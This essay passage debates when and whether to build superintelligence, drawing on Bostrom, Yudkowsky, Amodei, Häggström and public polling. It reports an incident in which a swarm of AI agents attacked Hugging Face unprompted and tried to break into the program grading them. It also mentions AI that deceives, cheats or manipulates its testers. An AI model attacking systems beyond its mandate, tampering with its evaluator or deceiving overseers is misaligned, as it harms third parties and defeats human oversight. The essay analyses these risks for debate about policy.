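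That product is 0.4 per cent if all eight probabilities are 50 per cent, but 43 per cent if they are all 90 per cent. Each probability must also be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. This can raise it a good deal, since an AI that improves itself and deceives people is more likely to escape control than one that does neither.

David Wood (2023), a fellow futurist who shares More's hopes, replied in *The rise of AI* that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways. Someone might hack or misconfigure it, or it might encounter conditions its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs. He therefore wanted to add probabilities instead of multiplying them. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each do give a combined chance of nearly 19 per cent. But Wood also expects a disaster to need two or more things to go wrong together, so the sound method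 is to multiply the probabilities along each route and then combine the routes.

In the comments, More replied that this objection gave him the most to think about. He had been uneasy about multiplying, and he agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to judge the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

Wood objected that More's message seemed to offer only two choices, to stop in fear or to rush towards the benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a lush valley beyond a dangerous river. They could turn back or plunge in, but they could also look for a place to build a bridge. More denied that he had left out this third option. His essay listed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, such as holding its makers liable for harm and making them recall faulty products. But he opposed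 a central Department of AI, because he thinks such agencies follow their own incentives and often end up serving the industry they regulate. Wood thinks regulators can do better if they let people learn from local failures and step in firmly only where a failure could ruin everyone.

So the two men disagree mostly about institutions and much less about how fast to go. But if a sympathetic reader who knew More's work thought the essay was a call to hurry, less careful readers probably did too.

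Yudkowsky and Soares put the warning first and then tell transhumanists that they share their goal. In the online supplement to their book, they grant that if superintelligence were safe, delaying it would lead to more deaths. But they expect it to kill the people it was supposed to save, so they place their hope in gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI and brain preservation instead. They compare rushing to build superintelligence to jumping off a cliff because the mountain air disagrees with you, when you could look for another way down.

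Yudkowsky and Soares also condemn people who would risk everyone's life for a small chance of their own immortality, calling this "mustache-twirling villainy". They advise these people, like everyone else, to sign up for brain preservation because it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. That is true if catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent will compare a 90 per cent chance of success with a procedure that nobody has yet reversed in a human brain, and will not be persuaded. Sharing transhumanists' goal may get Yudkowsky and Soares a hearing, but their argument still depends on how likely catastrophe is.

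Wood prefers to show people both outcomes at once. One of his scenarios is set on New Year's Eve, when the last mind on Earth is an isolated AI that is running out of power. It records its memories for any alien visitors, who may wonder how humanity bungled "the marvellous opportunity that was within its grasp". The story is a warning, but much of its sadness comes from the good future that humanity could have had.

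### What a good future adds to a warning

Some experimental evidence supports combining hope and warning. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and one that kills 80 per cent of humanity, or between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. Anyone who chose the second difference, as Parfit did, counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

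In the sample of the British public, only about a quarter did so. The share rose to about half when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they added that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a future far better than the present, without war or crime. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from thinking about the long term, and the rest from the quality of the future.

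This is a large effect, and it suggests that a campaigner who wants people to take extinction seriously should tell them what it would destroy. This fits the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, which rests on the size of the loss. But the participants had no trade-off to make, because the researchers told them that the good future would follow if humanity survived, not that the technology needed to bring it about might also kill everyone. A person who hears that superintelligence would end war and ageing could conclude that extinction would be an even greater tragedy, or that superintelligence should come sooner.

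Julian Fernando and colleagues studied whether imagining an ideal society makes people want to change their own. In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), they found that people more given to utopian thinking were also more inclined to criticise their society and to want to improve it. This was only a correlation, so in a second study they prompted some participants to imagine a utopia, which strengthened their intentions to criticise society and change it. A third study supported the explanation that people are moved by picturing the ideal and then comparing the present with it.

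If this carries over to AI, a campaigner should describe the good future before describing the obstacles to it. But an intention to change society can lead people to opposite actions. Someone inspired by the prospect of a world without ageing might campaign for safety research, or might join a company that is trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can.

Neither team compared a hopeful message about AI with an alarming one, and neither asked whether people who like the vision would rather reach it sooner or more safely, which is the question transhumanists disagree about. Surveys of the public may also be weak evidence about the few thousand developers, investors and officials who largely decide how fast AI develops, since many of them already have strong reasons to move quickly.

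### How one advocate changed his emphasis

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has emphasized hope, danger and delay in turn. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained why he had said so little about the benefits of AI until then. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He feared that praise of AI from an AI company would sound like propaganda. He disliked leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought that the few people who discuss radical futures often put others off with a science-fiction tone full of uploaded minds and space travel.

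The last reason is awkward for transhumanists, because Bostrom's largest numbers refer to minds on computers and the settlement of space. Amodei described a similar hope in plainer terms. He wrote about health, mental illness, poverty, peace and work in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He argued that more and better researchers could make basic biological discoveries, such as gene editing, at least ten times as often, but that experiments on cells and people would still take time. He wrote the essay because he thought that people need something to fight for and that fear is not enough to make them rise above their quarrels.

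His point about markets is a good reason for someone with limited time to work on the risks. If the benefits will come anyway, praising them achieves little. The argument is less convincing for a seventy-year-old, who needs a cure for ageing soon, and it does not cover benefits that no company can sell at a profit.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) warned of AI with destructive goals, terrorists and dictators who might use AI, mass unemployment and the side effects of very rapid change. He thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, but many politicians had switched from talking about risk to talking about opportunity. He partly blamed campaigners for this shift. In his view, some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, sounding religious or like science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the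 evidence to justify them. A backlash followed. He wanted people to avoid "doomerism", admit uncertainty and ask for the lightest rules that would work.

Near the end of the same essay, Amodei also attributes the lack of restraint to the trillions of dollars a year that AI is worth. That much money could have led politicians to focus on opportunity no matter how politely campaigners spoke. He offers no evidence that would separate the effect of the money from the effect of the campaigners' tone, so his advice about tone is reasonable but unproven.

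Zvi Mowshowitz was sharper in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calling "doomerism" a slur against people who state the danger more plainly than Amodei does. He read Amodei as telling people that AI might kill everyone but that they should be careful not to take this too seriously or ask for anything too burdensome. This is partly unfair, since Amodei accepted that stronger measures might become necessary if the evidence grew. But Mowshowitz was right that it is odd to compare the danger to the most serious national security threat in a century and then ask for the lightest possible rules.

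Amodei also wrote in January that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue. He thought democracies could, at most, keep advanced chips from those countries and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down.

He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The agents had also tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the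 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei still began with the promise of AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He defended his earlier opposition to a pause by saying that the AI of 2023 was too weak to learn from, and that studying the dangers with it would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current systems can deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to save the pause until a nearly finished system exists.

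Like Yudkowsky in 2002, Amodei kept his ideal and changed his mind about the danger, though his view changed much less. His essays do not show which emphasis works best, because a serious incident and faster AI changed his audience at the same time as he changed his message.

### What each message can cost

Hope can lead people to rush. Wood thinks some developers are in a hurry partly because they believe that each day without superintelligence means around 100,000 more deaths from ageing, which makes the risks of AI look hypothetical to them by comparison. He admits that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries matter too, and he does not try to measure how much each contributes. He would instead offer the hope that existing biotechnology and AI might end ageing without superintelligence. Barnett's doubts about that plan apply here, since a campaign that promises a slower cure still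 has to show that one is likely.

Supporters of speed can also present hope as a warning. According to Mindplex, other participants in the January 2026 debate answered Yudkowsky by stressing the existential risk of *not* building AI. Under Bostrom's definition, never building AI would count as an existential catastrophe, but waiting thirty years to build it would not.

A cheerful opening can also include an assumption about risk. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to start with AI's great potential and the claim that all will be well if everyone does their job. Amodei does believe that the right choices can make the risks very small. AI's potential to cure cancer is no evidence for that belief, but a reader who has just read a page about cures may be more willing to accept it.

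An honest warning about extinction will usually look like a false alarm. Suppose campaigners correctly say that the chance of extinction is 20 per cent. Four times out of five it will not happen, and many people will conclude that the campaigners were wrong. If it does happen, nobody will be alive to credit them. Campaigners can limit the damage to their credibility by also predicting smaller things that people can check. Amodei partly did this by giving a timeframe of six to twelve months, but he said only what a swarm *could* do, so if no attack comes, that will hardly count against him.

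Very dark warnings can also discourage people trying to help. In *On optimism and pessimism*, Häggström (2024) says he used to wish that Yudkowsky had shown more humility about humanity's chances in two bleak 2022 essays, for the sake of researchers who admired him. He changed his mind because of a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which ranked how hard it might be to make AI safe on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. Since nobody knows the answer, experts who give their honest opinions help one another decide what kind of work to do. If Yudkowsky had pretended to be more hopeful, developers might have trusted an AI that only looked safe in the laboratory.

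Häggström is much more worried by pessimism about whether people can agree to hold back than by pessimism about whether AI can be made safe. AI safety is mostly a technical question, so pessimism doesn't change the answer much. But pessimism can make rivals less likely to hold back, because their decisions depend partly on what they expect each other to do.

A small game with invented numbers shows how this happens. Each of two companies values the outcome at 10 if both wait, 8 if it races while its rival waits, 4 if both race, and 0 if it waits while its rival races. If q is the probability that the rival will wait, waiting is worth 10q and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), so waiting is better when q is above two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to wait will wait, and one that thinks the chance is 60 per cent will race, although both would prefer that everyone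 wait. A campaigner who persuades each company that the other will not wait can therefore cause the race he predicts.

Häggström's example was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in a 2024 report urged the United States to race ahead and thought China would hold back only if a clearly stronger America forced it to. A commenter replied that China's leaders could fear disaster but fear falling behind more. Häggström agreed that they would face conflicting incentives, but said there was little evidence either way, and that they might not want to build something that could compete with them for power. Amodei's claim in January that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" carries the same danger. A campaigner should say so if it is true, but saying it confidently when nobody knows makes an agreement less likely.

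Fear can also outlast the reasons for it. Amodei and More both say regulation reduced the benefits of nuclear power, and Amodei also blames misplaced fear. The example shows that caution can hold back a technology for decades, but not that the caution becomes permanent, since many countries still run reactors and some are building new ones. Bostrom's fear of an endless pause is more serious where one authority could enforce a ban everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares say they dream of a transhumanist future, but saying so does not by itself prevent an endless pause, and the treaty they want would ban advanced AI indefinitely. A promise of eventual superintelligence would be more credible if it came with conditions for ending the ban.

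### Asking for delay without giving up the goal

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, tried to avoid these drawbacks by asking for delay without renouncing the goal. Amodei linked to it in September and built his own proposal around its title. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree with other companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

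The heads of rival companies quickly welcomed this. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to let in evaluators too, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share sale, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its computing, so both were asking investors to fund more of the work Amodei wanted to slow.

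Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Altman responded by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips. This may reassure an American official who fears losing the race, but a Chinese official would conclude that the delay is meant to keep his country behind. An appeal for worldwide delay has to persuade both officials, and hope may do that better than fear, since both countries would gain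 from a cure for cancer.

Some readers doubted Amodei's motives. Alberto mentions the view that the September essay was marketing ahead of the share sale, though he chose to take its worries at face value. Quartz had already read the January essay as partly a positioning statement. In 2024 Amodei had feared that praise of AI would look like propaganda, and by 2026 some people saw his warnings as propaganda too. The head of an AI company probably can't escape this suspicion by choosing his words, but he can let outsiders check his claims and make sacrifices that a mere salesman would avoid.

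Some of the checking has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators. He added that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry and that the United States had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So the American government had taken up parts of the plan despite Trump's refusal to slow down. Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement and pace their work. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

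The delays Amodei has accepted so far are short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, notes that under the proposed law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily promised only 14 days. Häggström calculates that if humanity is six model generations away from losing control, the promise would delay that by at most 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

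In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Over six generations, the waiting periods in his proposed law would add up to twelve to eighteen months, which is close to that goal, while the voluntary ones fall far short. Both totals overstate the delay, because a company can keep using older AI to improve its models while it waits.

People who want superintelligence for their own benefit have little reason to object to such a short delay. By the earlier estimate for people now alive, waiting 84 days is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, and waiting eighteen months is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a little over one point. Anyone who thinks safety research achieves anything should probably accept the 84-day delay, and many would accept the longer one.

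Häggström wants companies to go much further and stop building such systems even if their rivals don't. Supporters call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in late 2026, and Häggström counts Mowshowitz and Buterin among those who answered in its favour. The pause would itself serve as a warning, and a company that gave up its revenue to issue it would be hard to accuse of marketing. But a company could do this only once, and if its rivals carried on, it would lose the leading position from which, in Amodei's view, a careful company can best get the others to adopt safer practices.

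## Who may accept the risk, and whether hope distorts judgement

A company that pauses, or refuses to, decides for eight billion people who would not all choose the same thing. Bostrom's life-expectancy figures describe an average person with forty years left. A healthy student can expect much longer and an 80-year-old with heart disease much less, so a launch date that suits one may be terrible for the other.

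### Who gains most from haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Someone who will probably die within five years can't wait for better odds. Someone whose life is miserable loses less if the launch goes wrong and gains more if it goes right.

The conflict between age groups is bigger than his averages suggest. The table applies his basic timing rule to people of four ages, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. It assumes that 5 per cent of 80-year-olds die each year and that the death rate halves for every eight years below 80, which is roughly the pattern in rich countries.

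| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 years | 2.4% |
| 50 | 15 years | 11% |
| 70 | 6.5 years | 25% |
| 80 | just under 3 years | 37% |

A launch timed to suit 80-year-olds would expose a 20-year-old to about fifteen times the risk she would choose for herself.

Bostrom then adds the moral premise that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Philosophers call this prioritarianism, and economists often build something like it into their measures of social welfare. Since the badly off have more to gain from haste, giving their benefits more weight shortens the optimal wait for the world as a whole.

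Bostrom finds that poor people have less time left on average than rich people, as well as worse lives, so the young populations of poor countries don't show that the poor can wait. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The richest countries are still ahead in the average number of years that people of all ages have left, though by much less.

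They might also get the new medicine late or never, and Bostrom sets aside the question of who shares in the benefits. Their chance of getting it matters less than one might expect in the choice between launching now and never launching. Someone with forty years left and only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the treatment would still gain life expectancy from a launch at any risk below 77 per cent.

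A more serious difficulty is that children killed by a failed launch would be among the worst-off people. A child killed at six has had far less life than someone who dies of old age at 85. Bostrom judges how badly off people are by their prospects before the launch. Someone who judges by how lives turn out will give those children great weight and want the risk much lower before anyone proceeds.

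### Whether seventy years are enough

If the length of a life is part of how fortunate a person is, then counting the years someone has left makes old people badly off, which favours haste. Measuring by years already lived favours patience instead, because it makes the young badly off, but Bostrom thinks that measure is mistaken. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill them both at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The younger one does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less.

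Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. He thinks that in rich countries people now aged about 80 have the shortest, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This would again favour haste. But the people with the shortest lifespans are probably younger than 80, since 80-year-olds in rich countries can expect to live to nearly 90.

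The strongest case for patience comes from the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup can't hold any more. Medical ethicists have a similar idea, the "fair innings", under which everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, but on the full cup view, living much past seventy would still add little.

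If years of life after 70 count for nothing, a launch loses most of its benefit. A 20-year-old would then be risking fifty years of life for fifty better ones. She could accept a risk of one in two if life after the launch were twice as good, or one in five if it were a quarter better. Both risks are far below the 97 per cent at which launching stops raising life expectancy in Bostrom's simplest model. Old people would have little to lose from an early launch, so prioritarians would be concerned mainly with the young, who might die before 70. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

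He still rejects the full cup. He suspects that people confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities, which a successful transition would remove. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People answering on the patients' behalf underestimated how much they wanted to keep their time. Survivors asked again a year later were willing to give up even less.

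This is good evidence that people over 70 value their lives highly, but it doesn't settle what is fair. An 80-year-old may want another year as much as anyone and still have a weaker claim to it than a 20-year-old when getting that year puts other people's lives at risk.

### Asking the passengers

None of these calculations of what would be good for people involves asking them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

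In medicine, a patient's informed consent includes the right to refuse. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, argues that this doesn't carry over to large engineering projects. Giving everyone a veto would block almost anything that affects many people, but without one, the people who are overruled have not consented in the medical sense. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In *full speed ahead* he specifically wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He adds that Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

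A majority can also impose delay on people who don't want it. An 85-year-old who would gladly accept the risk may die waiting for everyone else to agree. Häggström's position depends on a distinction between exposing people to a new danger, which requires their permission, and declining to build something that might save them, which does not. Most people accept some such distinction. A refusal is also easier to correct, because a later majority can change its mind, though this doesn't help people who have died in the meantime.

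The practical obstacle is bigger, because no institution can hold a worldwide vote and many people live under governments that don't allow free elections. A company that took the condition literally would wait a very long time, perhaps so long that the condition would amount to the ban Häggström was trying to avoid.

When a reader complained that Bostrom's surgery comparison left out the patient's right to decide, Bostrom replied that someone can analyse a choice to inform it, whoever ought to make it. This fits his other defence, that he was exploring one moral view rather than prescribing policy. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He imagines Bostrom telling a critic who calls him reckless that he had only worked out where one view leads. Häggström answers that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what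 he postpones, especially if a misaligned AI might arrive before he publishes the rest.

Häggström attacks a conversation he made up, though Bostrom's real replies were not very different. It is normal in philosophy to work out what a view implies without endorsing it. Bostrom had also published his impersonal analysis in 2003, so readers can compare the two analyses. But he does not always make his claims conditional. He states flatly that surgery is the right comparison, and he closes with "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which a politician can repeat without mentioning any of the assumptions behind it. Bostrom granted that people would plausibly quote him that way.

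### What people say when pollsters ask

Polling gives a rough idea of how far the United States is from meeting Häggström's condition. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found 64 per cent against developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the 64 per cent down into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it. So up to 70 per cent might eventually agree to its development if developers could show that it was safe. The institute's fuller analysis reports that a majority expect superhuman AI to arrive anyway.

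Public support for preventing superintelligence has hardly changed in two years. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, commissioned by a think tank, in which 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Häggström cites it as evidence that a silent majority favours slowing AI development.

But the answers depend a good deal on how the question is put. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. In the same month, Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults a simpler question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent wanted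 to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. A bill with a regulator attached may sound more reasonable than a pause alone, and the first poll sampled likely voters rather than all adults.

A third survey that month, of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from it and thought America had to keep ahead of China. They wanted AI to develop more slowly, which fits the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), in which 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

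In that last poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60, as Bostrom's account of their interests predicts. This only weakly supports his account, since the young may have been thinking about jobs, and CBS found that views didn't closely follow age. Bostrom also warns that what people say they want may differ from what would benefit them, for instance because they love their grandchildren or disagree about the odds.

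An election fought over AI risk still looks unlikely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues. People may doubt that their vote could change anything, or may not quite believe what they told the pollster.

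None of these pollsters asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for a much longer life, which is the number Bostrom's models need. Häggström guesses that most people would think it crazy to offer them a thousand years of life at a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. There is no better evidence for the opposite view.

A few people have named the highest probability of extinction they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who won't state his own, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Some people building these systems think the risk exceeds Aaronson's limit. Common Dreams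 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent.

Cremer and Kemp object to this kind of arrangement in *Democratising Risk*. They think it is undemocratic for a small, powerful and unrepresentative group to tie a subject that affects everyone to its own unusual beliefs. They want to bring people with other values into the study of existential risk and to have its policy recommendations decided democratically. Their objection applies to cautious experts as well as hasty ones, so the treaty Yudkowsky has proposed, backed by air strikes on data centres, would also need agreement from people who do not already share his forecast.

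### Whether hope bends the forecasts

Voters can decide how much danger is acceptable, but they depend on forecasters to estimate how much danger there is. Many of those forecasters badly want a particular answer.

The sociologist James Hughes, who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, raised this problem in *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008). Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will soon end and that a perfect one will replace it. Hughes traced it through several religions and revolutionary politics, and also saw it in predictions of a technological Singularity. He thought it can lead believers to exaggerate the chance of paradise or doom, and that they may become fatalistic or look to a saviour. He didn't want to eliminate it, because such hopes also move people to act when institutions are slow. He thought people could correct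 for the bias if they knew its history and looked for it in their own ideas.

In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), Philippe Verdoux challenged a less openly stated assumption, that technology has steadily made life better and will go on doing so. He thought the historical record was much less favourable, and noted that the means of destroying humanity are products of technical progress. He did not think transhumanists had to give up their programme as a result, because someone can favour enhancing people on the grounds that the future looks dangerous, without believing in progress. That seems right, so his critique weakens one popular reason for optimism more than it weakens transhumanism.

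A forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be correct. Sceptics had suggested a more testable flaw, that forecasters place the arrival of human-level AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found no sign of this. They did find that many forecasters, expert and amateur, put AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were writing. The dates were therefore poor evidence of when AI would arrive, but apparently not because the forecasters feared death. The study does not show whether hope lowers people's estimates of *risk*, which would matter more here.

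### Arguments and motives

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that the wish to build AGI grew out of transhumanism and six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. They group these movements under the acronym TESCREAL and argue that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics and retain its discriminatory attitudes. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against a defined purpose.

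The point about testing matters regardless of who makes it, and Häggström reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. He argues that no finite set of tests covers every situation a general system will meet, and that a system good at manipulating people could manipulate the staff testing it. Both arguments add to the doubts about Bostrom's plan to launch a system once it keeps passing tests.

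Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist, but that would not make a cure for ageing less valuable. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, answering earlier versions of the charge in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), objected that it lumps together movements that disagree with one another and ignores transhumanists on the political left. Yudkowsky and More, both former Extropians, disagree over haste, which supports the first point. It would matter if prejudice now affected whose lives count in a decision or who receives the benefits, and people can look for evidence of that directly, without settling how much transhumanism owes to eugenics.

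In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, criticises what he calls an ideology of technological salvation. He argues that this ideology reduces every problem to a technical one, serves the technology industry's profits and promises an escape from death. He regards both the AI paradise and the AI apocalypse as fantasies. If he is right, the dispute about timing has no basis, because there is neither a paradise to hurry towards nor a catastrophe to avoid.

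But that conclusion depends on whether superintelligence is feasible, and a billionaire's wish to live for ever isn't evidence for or against that. Becker's doubts about settling space are better founded than most, but a seventy-year-old's hope for a cure for ageing doesn't depend on settling space. Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed doesn't depend on enormous future populations either. Becker's case is strongest against claims that AI will solve poverty or climate change, where laws and distribution are often bigger obstacles than missing inventions.

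Motives matter when readers can't easily check a claim themselves. Readers can check Bostrom's formula whatever he hopes for, but people outside an AI company can't easily check its claim that a new model is safe. A company that stands to earn billions from the model has a reason to believe that claim too readily. This is an argument for outside evaluators even if everyone at the company is sincere.

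Guessing at particular people's motives is much less useful. In 2025 Häggström called this "a fraught and potentially uncharitable exercise" and kept it brief. He ruled out ignorance, because Altman and Amodei had both signed a public statement about extinction risk and Amodei had put the danger at 10 to 25 per cent. He suggested that the heads of AI companies believe someone else would build it anyway, distrust their rivals, feel sure they can handle the problem and respond to the market. In *full speed ahead* he went further, writing that glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money does, and he worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press on. Later the same year Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Häggström thinks the proposed slowdown is far too small, but someone relying on his diagnosis would not have predicted even that.

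A reader can use Bostrom's basic model to test how much wishful thinking would change the advice on when to launch. Suppose the risk of launching today is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A hopeful forecaster who puts today's risk at 25 per cent will recommend launching after 2.8 years instead of 9.4. The risk will then be 37 per cent, not the 19 per cent he expects, and launching that early will reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by about 88 years. If today's risk is really 25 per cent and a gloomy forecaster puts it at 50, he will recommend waiting too long, which will reduce their life expectancy by about 52 years.
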